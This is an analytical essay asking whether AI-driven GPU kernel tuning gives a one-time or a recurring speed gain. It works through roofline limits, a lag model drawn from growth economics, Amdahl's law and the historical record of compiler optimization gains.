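# Whether automated kernel optimization is a one-off saturating gain or a recurring one

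## What a kernel is, and why its speed has a ceiling

A kernel is a program that runs one operation of an AI model, or several fused operations, on an accelerator, which is a chip built for parallel arithmetic, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). When a language model answers a question or takes a training step, the chip runs a long sequence of kernels. Matrix multiplication usually takes 60 to 80 percent of GPU time, according to *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026), and most of the rest goes to normalization, positional embeddings and softmax, the step that turns raw scores into weights that add up to one. Two kernels that return the same numbers can differ several-fold in speed.

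Fast kernels have long been written by a small group of specialists, who may spend weeks on a single matrix multiplication. AI systems now do part of this work. For example, Jaber and Jaber built a simple system in which a language model edits one kernel file, and a fixed test checks the output and times the run. The system keeps the edit only if the kernel got faster. Each round takes about 90 seconds, so the system can run 300 to 400 rounds in a night.

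Some people expect automated kernel optimization to yield a one-time gain, because code cannot run faster than the hardware allows. Others expect the gain to recur, because new chips, number formats and model architectures keep creating code that nobody has tuned. Both views rest on a formula for the highest speed a kernel can reach, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### From memory to the matrix units

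A model's weights and intermediate results sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. A kernel moves them through a cache shared by the whole chip and into the small, fast memory of each processing unit. These units contain Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix (4 by 4, for instance). Other work, such as adding two lists of numbers, runs on more general cores. Results return to HBM by the same route.

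The fast memories are small. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists 80 GB of HBM for the A100, an older data-center GPU, and 40 MB for its shared cache, so the cache can hold only 1/2,000 as much data as the HBM. Much of a kernel's speed therefore depends on which data it keeps in fast memory and for how long.

### The roofline

Moving the data takes at least as long as the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. The arithmetic takes at least as long as the number of operations divided by the chip's peak arithmetic rate. If the two overlap perfectly, the longer one sets the running time. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put the same limit in terms of speed:

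> attainable rate = min(peak rate, arithmetic intensity × bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. Williams and colleagues preferred "operational intensity" because they counted only the traffic between the caches and main memory. Later GPU papers often count the same traffic but keep the older term. On a graph with intensity on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, the formula gives a line that rises and then goes flat, which is why the model is called the roofline. The sloped and flat parts meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak rate divided by bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits kernels to the left of this point, and arithmetic limits those to the right.

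One example is the B200, a data-center GPU of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, running in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI models. NVIDIA lists 36 PFLOPS (thousand trillion operations per second) for a board of eight, but that figure assumes sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip zeros. The dense figure is half that, 18 PFLOPS for the board, or 2,250 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) per chip. NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 64 TB/s for the eight GPUs of a DGX B200 server, or 8 TB/s each. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives the same two per-chip numbers. The ridge is therefore 2,250 / 8, or about 281 operations per byte. A July 2025 NVIDIA datasheet lists "up to 62 TB/s" for eight GPUs, which would move the ridge to 290, but the difference doesn't affect anything below.

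Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about 2N³ operations. A BF16 number takes up two bytes, so reading two matrices and writing one moves 6N² bytes if each number moves only once. The intensity is therefore 2N³ / 6N² = N/3 operations per byte. For N = 4,096 that is about 1,365, far above the ridge. The arithmetic takes 61 microseconds, while moving the data takes only 13. Arithmetic remains the limit for square matrices down to about N = 844.

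ReLU, an elementwise operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, is at the low end of the intensity range. For each element it reads two bytes, does one operation and writes two bytes, so its intensity is 0.25 operations per byte. By the formula, it can reach at most 2 TFLOPS, less than a thousandth of the chip's peak. Rewriting that kernel on its own will not raise this limit.

The same layer can be limited by either arithmetic or memory bandwidth, depending on the batch size. In NVIDIA's guide, a linear layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs 315 operations per byte at a batch size of 512, and 1 operation per byte at a batch size of 1.

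### What tuning changes

The figure of N/3 holds only if the kernel transfers each number once. A naive kernel computes each entry of the result separately and fetches a whole row and a whole column for it, so it performs half an operation per byte. Tiling divides the result into blocks. For a 128 × 128 block, the kernel loads a strip of 128 rows and a strip of 128 columns piece by piece into on-chip memory and uses each number 128 times, which raises the intensity from 0.5 to 64 operations per byte. Neighbouring blocks need some of the same strips, so the shared cache can save some of the repeated fetches from memory.

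FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention (the operation that relates each token of a text to the others), uses the same idea. It computes attention in tiles that fit on the chip, so it moves less data to and from HBM. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention is two to three times as fast as standard implementations in PyTorch, the usual software framework for AI models.

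Fusion joins several operations into one kernel, which saves time because the intermediate results never go out to memory. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, an early test of kernel writing by language models, includes a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined a matrix multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling, and the result ran about three times as fast as PyTorch's version. On a B200, reading a 4,096-square BF16 matrix from HBM and writing it back takes at least 8 microseconds, compared with 61 microseconds for the multiplication that produced it. Four unfused elementwise steps would therefore increase the running time by more than half.

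A kernel's speed also depends on how well it overlaps loading data with computing. If the 4,096-square product loaded all its data first and computed afterwards, it would take 74 microseconds instead of 61. Good kernels avoid this by giving groups of threads different jobs. *AVO* (2026) describes this division in FlashAttention-4, the version for Blackwell. Some groups move data while others compute the softmax and others rescale the running result, and they signal each other to hand work over. *GPU-Accelerated ANNS* (2026) notes that reusing data more moves a kernel to the right on the graph, and using parallelism and instructions better moves it up.

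The roofline is an idealization that usually overstates a kernel's maximum speed. A small job cannot fill the chip, which is why NVIDIA's guide lists latency as a third limit. Another circuit may also reach its limit first. *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that the B200 has roughly double the matrix rate of its predecessor, the H100, but is no faster at computing the exponentials that softmax needs. On-chip memory is also often too small for full reuse. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark that scores kernels against hardware limits, accounts for this in its bounds. A gain computed from the simple roofline is therefore the most that tuning could bring, and the actual gain will often be smaller.

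### Utilization and headroom

Utilization is the achieved arithmetic rate divided by the chip's peak rate. Headroom is the factor by which a kernel could still speed up before it reaches its bound. When arithmetic is the limit, headroom is the reciprocal of utilization, so a kernel at 71 percent of peak can speed up by at most a factor of 1 / 0.71 = 1.41. A kernel limited by memory is better compared with peak bandwidth, because its utilization can be low even when it has no headroom. A perfect ReLU kernel, for example, would show less than 0.1 percent utilization.

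On an H100, Jaber and Jaber found that PyTorch's default, which calls NVIDIA's own library, multiplied two 4,096-square matrices in 183 microseconds. That is about 750 TFLOPS, or 76 percent of the peak of roughly 990, so it could run at most about 1.3 times faster. Their own starting kernel took 494 microseconds and could run at most about 3.6 times faster, but NVIDIA's engineers had already achieved most of that speedup in their library.

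For RMSNorm, a normalization step, PyTorch's default implementation took 510 microseconds at the largest size, while the fused kernel took 96, making it 5.3 times as fast. The fused kernel already moves data at 83 percent of peak bandwidth, so no later version of it on that chip can run more than 1.2 times as fast.

### The two views

Williams and colleagues describe tuning as a series of ceilings below a final limit, the roof. Each ceiling can be removed by a particular optimization. On the AMD processor in their example, the arithmetic ceilings were 2.2 and 8.8 billion operations per second, and the roof was 17.6 billion. The case for a one-off gain starts from limits like these, because an AI system may tune a kernel faster than a person but faces the same roof.

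Experts also have good reason to tune the most heavily used kernels first, so the kernels where a speedup would matter most tend to have the least room for improvement. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3 percent over FlashAttention-4 on the B200, with a slight slowdown in one of the four settings tested. Some researchers already build in a stopping point. Lin and colleagues regard a problem as solved once its baseline, the existing implementation they measure against, comes close to the bound, and Jaber and Jaber's system moves on to another kernel when the current one reaches 90 percent of peak.

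A new chip alone does not make the gain recurring either. Suppose utilization falls from 70 to 40 percent when the chip arrives, and tuning brings it back to 70. Tuning has then only restored the earlier utilization, and the lasting improvement came from the chip.

Those who expect a recurring gain argue that the ceiling moves. Lin and colleagues argue that manual tuning cannot keep pace indefinitely with new hardware features and increasingly complex models, so automation becomes necessary. They point to mixture-of-experts models, state-space models and linear attention, each of which has its own operations, and they estimate that a single frontier model may contain dozens of operations that need specialized kernels. They offer this argument as motivation for a benchmark, without supporting figures, and it is more about how much kernel work there will be than about how much speed that work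 will yield.

Past experience gives some support to the view that the gains recur. Jaber and Jaber name four components, among them rotary position embeddings and RMS normalization, that went into production models before the libraries had dedicated kernels for them. Slow kernels can also distort what researchers build next. Established architectures have years of tuning behind them, as the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab observes, and a better design can lose the comparison because nobody has yet written fast code for it. If so, automation would both restore utilization after each change and shorten the lag between a new chip or architecture and well-tuned kernels for it. Developers could then adopt designs they would otherwise have passed over. As long as the field kept running some untuned code, further gains would be available.

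### What holds the roof in place

Both sides can accept the formula because the roofline it gives is fixed only for a given chip, format and algorithm. In an early example from Williams and colleagues, AMD replaced a two-core processor with a four-core one. The peak rate rose slightly more than fourfold but the memory bandwidth stayed the same, so the ridge moved from 1.0 to 4.4 and a kernel with an intensity of 1 gained nothing.

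The table compares the B200 with Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, in BF16, FP8 (8-bit) and FP4 (4-bit). The peaks are NVIDIA's dense figures, and Rubin's are preliminary. The ridge points are based on memory bandwidths of 8 TB/s for the B200 and 22 TB/s for Rubin.

| Format | B200 peak (TFLOPS) | B200 ridge (operations per byte) | Rubin peak (TFLOPS) | Rubin ridge (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
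| BF16 | 2,250 | 281 | 4,000 | 182 |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 563 | 17,500 | 795 |
| FP4 | 9,000 | 1,125 | 35,000 | 1,591 |

From the B200 to Rubin, the ridge falls in BF16 and rises in the narrower formats. Multiplying two 600×600 matrices in BF16 takes 200 operations per byte, so it is limited by memory on the B200 and by arithmetic on Rubin. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) cites such switches as one reason performance is hard to predict across GPU generations. A narrower format also raises the kernel's operations per byte, because the same numbers take up fewer bytes.

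Changing the algorithm can matter more than either. In tests on an Intel GPU, *Xe-Forge* (2026) found that matrix kernels mostly ran near peak already, and that the remaining gains came from restructuring the calculation to use fewer operations. One task in the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's benchmark is to multiply a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. PyTorch's version does the full multiplication, but several language models wrote kernels that only scale each row, which ran more than 12 times as fast.

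Whether the gains recur therefore depends on how often the chip, the format and the algorithm change, and on how far existing code falls short each time. A plain ReLU kernel that uses all of one chip's memory bandwidth will probably use nearly all of the next chip's without changes. Attention kernels carry over less well, even between chips of the same generation. Blackwell's data-center chips have a separate on-chip memory for the results of matrix multiplications and new instructions that go with it, and the consumer chips have neither. Kernels written for the consumer chips therefore cannot make full use of the data-center chips, according to *MpFA* (2026), and attention needs to be redesigned around the new memory and instructions.

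## A simple model of one-off and recurring gains

Redesigning attention kernels for every new chip is recurring work. Whether the gain also recurs depends on the meaning of "recurring", which people use for quite different situations.

Suppose an AI system retunes a company's kernels and everything runs 20 percent faster from then on. The company keeps that speedup but gets it only once. Now suppose that a new chip arrives every two years and the old code runs badly on it. Engineers used to take a year to fix the code and the AI system takes days, so the company avoids most of a year of slow running with each new chip. In a third case, the company's computing power used to double every two years and now doubles every eighteen months indefinitely. Only the third case changes the long-run growth rate of computing power, but all three can look alike on a chart for a few years.

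### Levels and growth rates

Economists met the same confusion when debating why some countries grow faster than others. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, separated growth effects, which change an economy's long-run growth rate, from level effects, which raise or lower its growth path without changing the slope. In the standard model he reviewed, a country that saves more ends up richer but doesn't grow faster. Removing trade barriers also has a level effect. Lucas considered a 5 percent loss of output enormous, but removing such a loss over ten years adds only half a percentage point to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterward.

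Kernel tuning raises utilization, which cannot exceed 1. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, treats misallocation, meaning workers and capital in the wrong places, the same way. He writes productivity as the stock of ideas multiplied by a misallocation term that is at most 1. Reducing misallocation therefore raises output only until that term reaches 1.

Level effects can still be large and last a long time. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950, and Jones attributes more than 80 percent of this growth to changes that are level effects in his model. Rising education alone contributed about half a percentage point a year. He calls the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", but if it is even roughly right, people could have spent half a century mistaking a series of level effects for permanent growth. So even if kernel tuning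 is a level effect, it could matter a lot or a little over the next decade.

### The lag model

A small model shows the value of a shorter lag. A new chip arrives every T years and replaces the old one at once. Utilization on each chip starts at u0, rises linearly to u1 over a lag of L years, and stays there until the next chip arrives. For now, L is at most T.

During the lag, average utilization is halfway between u0 and u1. For the remaining T − L years it is u1. Averaged over the whole T years, this gives:

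> mean utilization = u1 − (u1 − u0) × L / (2T)

This example uses u0 = 0.35, u1 = 0.70 and T = 2. These values are illustrative, and real utilization varies a great deal between kernels and chips. If each chip has twice the peak rate of the one before, a fall in utilization from 0.70 to 0.35 means that the old code runs at the same speed on the new chip as on the old one until somebody rewrites it.

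| Lag (years) | Mean utilization | Gain from removing the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.525 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.6125 | 14% |
| 0 | 0.70 | none left |

Suppose the peak rate doubles with each chip, and all rates are in units of the first chip's peak. A company with a two-year lag averages 0.525 on the first chip, then 1.05, 2.10 and 4.20 on the next three, while a company with no lag averages 0.70, 1.40, 2.80 and 5.60. Both averages double with every chip, so they grow at the same rate. The absolute gain from having no lag rises from 0.175 to 1.40, but the ratio between the two averages stays at 1.33.

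If the slower company removes its lag when the third chip arrives, its average rises from 1.05 to 2.80 in that generation, a factor of 2.67 instead of 2, which leaves it 33 percent higher than it would have been. After that, the average doubles with each chip again and stays about ten months ahead of its old path. In a faster-growing field, the same gain is equivalent to less time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts recent growth in effective compute for AI training, which is hardware compute multiplied by software efficiency, at roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, a 33 percent gain is equivalent to about six and a half weeks of growth.

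The gain over the old practice lasts only as long as the work continues. If the company switched off its AI system, the old lag would return with the next chip. An ordinary one-off gain, such as code that carries over from chip to chip, is also a level effect, but it lasts without further work.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expect this pattern for AI software in general. They argue that even if software gains had already leveled off, better chip designs would allow further improvements specific to those designs. They don't estimate how large these improvements could be.

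### An older version of the same idea

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, built a model closely related to the lag model. American farmers with more schooling adopted new techniques sooner, and Nelson and Phelps wanted to know how this affects an economy. In their first model, the technology in use equals the best technology available w years ago, and education shortens w. A shorter delay raises the level of technology in use, which then grows at the same rate as before.

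In their model, the benefit of faster adoption is larger when the best available technology advances faster, and it is zero if that technology stands still. The lag model behaves similarly. Removing a one-year lag adds 14 percent if a new chip arrives every two years and 33 percent if one arrives every year. If no new chips came, the code would eventually reach u1 and stay there, and automation would then bring no further gain.

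A fixed delay ignores the fact that people adopt a technique sooner when it is more profitable, so in Nelson and Phelps's second model, the technology in use improves in proportion to its distance from the best available. For kernels, this means that engineers make faster progress when more headroom is left, which is probably more realistic than a straight line. If the hardware improves at a continuous rate of 35 percent a year and engineers close the gap at a rate of 70 percent a year, utilization settles at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.35), or two-thirds of what is possible. Doubling the engineers' speed raises utilization to four-fifths, a gain of 20 percent, and growth then returns to the hardware's 35 percent. So the result doesn't depend on assuming that progress follows a straight line.

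The size of the gain does depend on the details:

- **How the improvement arrives.** If engineers release nothing until a finished library is ready after a year, utilization stays at 0.35 for that whole year. Removing the lag then adds 33 percent instead of 14. If they fix the most heavily used kernels in the first weeks, it adds less than 14.
- **When the chips arrive.** A company that receives its chips at a steady rate over the two years has few of them while the code is still poor. In that case, removing a two-year lag adds 20 percent over the cycle, and removing a one-year lag adds only 4.
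- **How good the final code is.** An AI system might also end up with better kernels than the engineers did. Raising u1 from 0.70 to 0.80 with no lag adds 14 percent, as much as removing a one-year lag in the basic model.

Perfect tuning would bring utilization to 1 from the first day. That is 1.9 times the 0.525 of a company with a two-year lag, slightly less than the hardware gain from a single new chip in the model.

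### When the next chip comes too soon

If L is greater than T, the next chip arrives before the engineers have finished with the current one. With a four-year lag and a new chip every two years, utilization climbs from 0.35 to only 0.525 before it falls back. The mean becomes:

> mean utilization = u0 + (u1 − u0) × T / (2L)

Here that is 0.4375, so removing the lag adds 60 percent. The gain cannot exceed u1 / u0, a factor of 2, however slow the engineers are.

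This version is generous to the engineers, because utilization starts again at 0.35 however little they achieved on the previous chip. Suppose instead that old code runs no faster on a new chip with twice the peak rate, so utilization halves at each change. With the same four-year pace of work, it goes from 0.35 to 0.525 on the first chip, from 0.26 to 0.44 on the second and from 0.22 to 0.39 on the third. Eventually it rises from 0.175 to 0.35 on each chip, with a mean of 0.2625. A company that held utilization at 0.70 would get 2.7 times as much computation from the same chips.

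While utilization is declining, the company that tunes by hand falls further behind with every generation. Anyone comparing the two companies during those years would conclude that automation raises the growth rate. Once utilization stops declining, both companies grow at the same rate again.

The slide would continue if hand tuning took longer for each successive chip. Lin and colleagues make roughly this claim when they say that manual tuning cannot keep pace indefinitely. If they are right, automation has a growth effect relative to a world without it, because it prevents a slowdown, but computing power would still grow no faster than the hardware. People who disagree about whether the gain recurs may therefore be using different baselines, either last year's growth rate or what would have happened if engineers had continued without automation.

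### From one kernel to the whole job

So far, utilization has covered all of a company's code. Speeding up a single kernel has a smaller effect because the rest of the code takes as long as before. Amdahl (1967) made the same point about parallel processors, arguing that they would help less than their advocates hoped. About 40 percent of the instructions in production runs were data-management housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. He estimated that even if a specialized machine cut that share by half or somewhat more, parallel processing could reach at most five to seven times the sequential speed.

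His paper contains no equations. Hill and Marty, in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern version, in which somebody speeds up a fraction f of a computation by a factor s:

> overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

The fraction 1 − f of the original run time does not change, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − f), however large s is.

In Jaber and Jaber's tests, the fused RMSNorm kernel ran 5.3 times as fast as PyTorch's default. If normalization takes 5 percent of a model's running time, that speedup makes the whole model 4 percent faster, and a kernel that took no time would make it only 5 percent faster. If matrix multiplication takes 70 percent, a speedup of just 1.3 times makes the whole model 19 percent faster. Readers therefore learn little from a headline about a kernel that runs five or ten times as fast unless they also know its share of the running time.

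Each kernel's share of the running time also changes as tuning proceeds. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 70 percent of the time makes the whole job 54 percent faster and reduces that kernel's share to 54 percent. Doubling its speed again makes the job only 37 percent faster. After the first doubling, a kernel that took 10 percent of the original time takes 15 percent of the new total, so tuning code that hardly justified a week of an expert's time becomes more worthwhile. This gives an automated system new work on the same chip, although the combined gain is still a level effect.

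Amdahl's law can overstate or understate the gain from a faster kernel. It assumes that the parts of a job run one after another. If a chip computes while it exchanges data with other chips, and the exchange takes longer, a faster kernel may save no time. The law also assumes a fixed job, but people often use a faster machine for a larger one. Justin Rattner of Intel noted in a caption to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that larger problems can make the sequential part negligible. A developer who uses the saved time for a wider model may find that matrix multiplication takes up a larger share of the total time than before.

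The 33 percent gain from the lag model shrinks in the same way. Suppose kernels take up 80 percent of a training run's time, and communication between chips and data loading take up the rest. A 33 percent gain in kernel speed then makes the run 25 percent faster. If researchers spend half a project waiting for such runs and the rest thinking, writing code and discussing results, the whole project goes 11 percent faster.

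### What would raise the growth rate

The growth rate of useful computing power on a given number of chips is the sum of the growth rates of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, their utilization, and the useful results per arithmetic operation. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so its growth rate falls to zero in the long run, and a lasting increase in the overall growth rate has to come from better chips or algorithms.

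New chips could arrive more often. If each one doubles the peak rate, moving from a new chip every two years to one every year raises the peak rate's growth from 41 to 100 percent a year. Growth stays at the higher rate for as long as the new pace holds, and it would accelerate if the intervals kept shrinking. With a one-year lag, the move to annual chips also lowers mean utilization from 0.6125 to 0.525. This reduces computing power by 14 percent once, which is small next to the faster growth, and automated tuning could avoid it.

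Kernel automation could also be credited with the growth only if it made chips arrive sooner. It could do this where a chipmaker would otherwise delay a product because its software isn't ready. However, Davidson and colleagues describe longer delays in manufacturing. Factories can begin making a new chip design within weeks, but they need about a year to produce as many chips as already exist, and new factories take years to build.

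Reformulation, which means changing the algorithm to reduce its arithmetic or data movement, is a more direct route to recurring gains for an AI system that works on kernels. A single reformulation is a level effect like any other. But if developers found one every two years that made the whole job 1.3 times as fast, these reformulations would add about 14 percent a year. If chips also doubled in speed every two years, computing power would grow by 61 percent a year, compared with 41 percent from chips alone.

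Jones reports that proportional improvements have become harder to find in nearly every technology he and his colleagues examined. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year for decades, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. AI systems could supply extra effort for finding reformulations. In Jones's model, though, sustained growth requires effort to keep increasing. A one-time increase, even a very large one, raises growth only temporarily and has just a level effect in the long run.

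Growth can stay above its long-run rate for a long time. Jones calculates how many years growth takes to fall halfway from 2 percent to a long-run rate of 1 percent. It takes 14 years if improvements become harder to find as fast as they do in the American economy as a whole, and 203 years if they do so only as fast as in chipmaking. The fall is quicker in a field that grows faster. For a starting rate of 70 percent and a long-run rate of 35 percent, the same formula with the chipmaking value gives about six years. Neither the economy-wide value nor the chipmaking value comes from kernel work, so these figures mainly show how much the answer depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

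Faster kernels could also speed up the research that produces the next gain. Suppose each improvement makes research s times as fast, but the next improvement of the same size is h times as hard to find. The next one then takes h / s times as long, so gains come sooner and sooner only if s is greater than h. In the example with the training runs, a 33 percent gain in kernel speed makes research 11 percent faster, so the next 33 percent gain would come sooner only if it were less than 11 percent harder to find.

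Tuning alone cannot keep the loop going. A kernel at 0.70 utilization can gain at most another 43 percent, so after one gain of 33 percent, a second gain of that size is impossible on the same chip with the same algorithm. Forethought's model of AI research includes a similar limit, with the returns to further work falling to zero as software reaches its ceiling. The loop would continue only if the time saved led to new algorithms or new chips soon enough to make up for each improvement being harder to find than the last.

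## What decades of compiler optimization gained

Compilers translate source code into machine instructions, and since the 1950s many of them have also rewritten programs to run faster. An optimizing compiler might move a calculation out of a loop that would otherwise repeat it, or keep a number in the processor instead of fetching it from memory each time. No other kind of automated code optimization has such a long record, so the history of compilers is a good way to check whether the gains continued.

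### Proebsting's law

In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a programming-language researcher at Microsoft, claimed that better compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. He proposed this as a counterpart to the popular form of Moore's law, in which computers double in speed every 18 months.

Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, explains the arithmetic. Compile a program twice, once with the optimizer on and once with it off, and compare the running times. The ratio is the optimizer's whole contribution. Proebsting assumed a ratio of about 4 and about 36 years of compiler research. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so each took 18 years:

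> 4^(1/36) ≈ 1.039, or about 4 percent a year

Proebsting chose the two numbers so that the answer would echo Moore's law, and he didn't mean them as measurements. He was arguing that researchers should work on making programmers more productive. He made the same argument several years later in slides that Wiseman (2005) reproduced in *The Least Important Open Problem in Programming Languages*, whose title is Proebsting's description of compiler optimization. He argued that Moore's law was enough, and that algorithms and design made the big difference.

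### Scott's experiment

Scott ran the test that Proebsting had only sketched. He used SPEC95, a standard benchmark suite, on a Digital workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha 21164 processor. For the optimized builds, he took the best scores the manufacturer had published for a nearly identical machine, since manufacturers have a strong incentive to find the best settings. For the unoptimized builds, he compiled the programs himself with optimization turned off and averaged three runs.

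Optimization made the eight integer programs 3.3 times as fast on average, ranging from 2.4 times for a Lisp interpreter to 5.0 for a processor simulator. The nine floating-point programs, which do scientific calculations, became 8.1 times as fast on average, with a median of 5.9. Two of them gained about 17-fold, which raised the average.

Scott counted 45 years of compiler research, starting in 1955. Over that period, a speedup of 3.3 times is about 2.7 percent a year, or a doubling every 26 years. A speedup of 8.1 times is about 4.8 percent a year, or a doubling every 15 years. (Scott's own figures differ slightly because he rounded loosely.) He compared these rates with 60 percent a year from hardware and concluded that Proebsting's law was "probably true" and the reality somewhat grimmer. Anyone who wanted only speed would gain more by waiting for the next computer than for the next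 compiler. He also reported a reply from Bill Pugh, another compiler researcher, that nobody would turn down an available speedup of 3.3 times.

Even with optimization off, the C compiler still did some simple optimization, so the integer ratio understates what compilers contributed. Scott compiled the unoptimized floating-point programs with GNU Fortran, while the manufacturer presumably used its own compiler for the published scores, so part of the 8.1 may reflect the difference between the two compilers rather than the effect of optimization.

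### Old compilers against new ones

A more direct test is to compile the same program with an old compiler and a new one. In a blog post also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, Arseny Kapoulkine (2022) did this with LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler system. He compared version 2.7 (April 2010) with version 11 (August 2020) on meshoptimizer, an 8,500-line C++ library for processing 3D models.

In Kapoulkine's main comparison, ten of the twelve algorithms ran faster with the new compiler, and the best of them took 26 percent less time. The other two ran 4 to 5 percent slower. The geometric mean speedup across all twelve was 13 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected under Proebsting's law. The new compiler also took 2.2 times as long to compile the code. Kapoulkine suggested revising the law to a doubling every 50 years, with the interval still growing.

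He presented this as an evening's experiment and warned readers against taking it too seriously. In particular, he had already tuned the library carefully, so the compiler had less left to improve. Anton Ertl reported results that support this caution in a comment on an earlier version of the post, *How does clang 2.7 hold up in 2021?* (2021). Ertl had compiled several versions of one program with the 1997 and 2015 releases of GCC, another major open-source compiler. The barely tuned versions gained quite a lot from the newer compiler, while the well-tuned ones gained little.

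Kapoulkine's post prompted a similar test of Racket, a language descended from Lisp, with a very different result. *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* (samth, 2021) compares the running time of a single program, which draws the Mandelbrot fractal, on Racket versions from January 2004 and February 2021. The time fell from 18.57 seconds to 1.18, a speedup of 15.7 times, or a doubling of speed about every 4.3 years. A version of the program that used newer language features took 0.255 seconds, and a parallel version took 0.125, nearly 149 times as fast as in 2004.

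| Comparison | Period | Speedup | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer off and on, integer programs | 1955–2000 | 3.3 | 2.7% |
| Optimizer off and on, floating-point programs | 1955–2000 | 8.1 | 4.8% |
| LLVM 2.7 and LLVM 11, same C++ library | 2010–2020 | 1.13 | 1.2% |
| Racket in 2004 and 2021, same program | 2004–2021 | 15.7 | 17% |

The 17 percent comes from a single small benchmark, so it could be far off for other Racket programs. But a gap this wide between Racket and LLVM is unlikely to be all noise.

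### Why young compilers gain faster

Gains shrink as a compiler matures, mainly because compiler writers know which optimizations matter most and add those in the first few years. Later additions help fewer programs or help them less. *Peak memory transfer rate is best SPECint performance predictor*, a blog article, gives this explanation and reports figures for nine GCC releases between 2003 and 2010, all tested on one computer. GCC was already about 16 years old in 2003. Releases were roughly a year apart, and integer programs gained about 0.6 percent per release in 32-bit builds and 1.4 percent in 64-bit builds. A few floating-point programs gained much more in 32-bit builds, about 12 percent per release, though that estimate is imprecise.

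The article also allows for other explanations of the low rate. GCC's developers may have tuned it for these benchmarks long before and moved on to other kinds of programs. The standard settings also left out whole-program optimization, a main area of recent work. So the low rate may partly reflect a benchmark that was no longer informative.

Racket's developers achieved its large gain by replacing most of its implementation. By 2021 they had rebuilt it on Chez Scheme, a separate and long-established compiler, and samth doubts that the speedup was possible without such large changes. Some of Racket's 17 percent a year therefore came from adopting techniques that other compilers already used. An AI system that brought neglected kernels up to the standard of NVIDIA's libraries would make similarly rapid progress, then slow down once it had caught up.

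Mature compilers do sometimes produce a large jump. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012) found that scores on Libquantum, a program in the SPEC 2006 benchmark, rose 18-fold on unchanged Intel hardware. Libquantum does nearly all its work in one inner loop, which compiler writers found ways to optimize. The SPEC 2006 integer score is the geometric mean of twelve programs' scores, so this gain alone would raise it by 27 percent.

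Compilers are still improving. *GCC 15* (Christina, 2025), written for the chip designer Arm, reports gains of 3 to 5 percent on the SPEC 2017 benchmark from a single release. GCC has a major release about once a year, so similar gains in each release would match Proebsting's 4 percent a year. One release on one company's processors can't establish a trend, but it is evidence against Kapoulkine's suggestion that the doubling time only gets longer.

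### What the yearly rates leave out

Scott's ratios show how much optimization was worth on one machine at one time, but not when the gain arrived. If compiler writers had achieved the whole factor of 3.3 by 1970 and nothing since, Scott would have measured the same ratio and calculated the same 2.7 percent a year. If someone repeated his test in 2026 and found 3.3 again, the rate would fall to 1.7 percent only because the same gain was spread over 71 years. The annual rate therefore doesn't show that the gains were steady. Comparisons of successive compiler versions are better evidence of when gains arrived, and for LLVM and GCC they mostly show slow progress.

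The speed ratio between optimized and unoptimized code can grow even when compilers don't improve. Many C++ programmers write layers of small functions and rely on the compiler to remove them. Such code runs very slowly without optimization, so the ratio rises as more people write that way.

Both kinds of test also leave out the work of keeping up with new processors. Machine code for an Alpha doesn't run on a Pentium, and a compiler needs information about each processor's instructions and timings to produce good code for it. By 1999, Cygnus, a company that sold support for GCC, had created 175 combinations of host (the machine that runs the compiler) and target (the machine that runs the resulting program), according to *Whole-program optimization*. The work continues in GCC 15, which adds support for new Arm cores and FP8 numbers, as well as new tuning for Arm's server processors.

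Suppose compiler writers restored a 3.3-fold advantage on ten processors in a row. Running Scott's test on any one of them would give 3.3. A reader who saw only the 2.7 percent would miss that the work had been repeated and that, as in the lag model, the advantage would last only while somebody kept doing it.

None of these tests measured how large that loss would be. It may be small for ordinary processors, since in Kapoulkine's tests code from a 2010 compiler ran only about 11 percent slower than code from a 2020 one, probably on a machine newer than the older compiler. However, he apparently didn't set either compiler to use the newest instructions. Designers of ordinary processors also do much of the adapting themselves. For example, Danowitz and colleagues list out-of-order execution, in which the chip rearranges a program's instructions as it runs, among the features that made single-threaded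 programs faster. Programmers have to do more of this work for AI accelerators, as the redesign of attention kernels for Blackwell shows, so failing to update code for a new accelerator probably loses more speed than these figures suggest.

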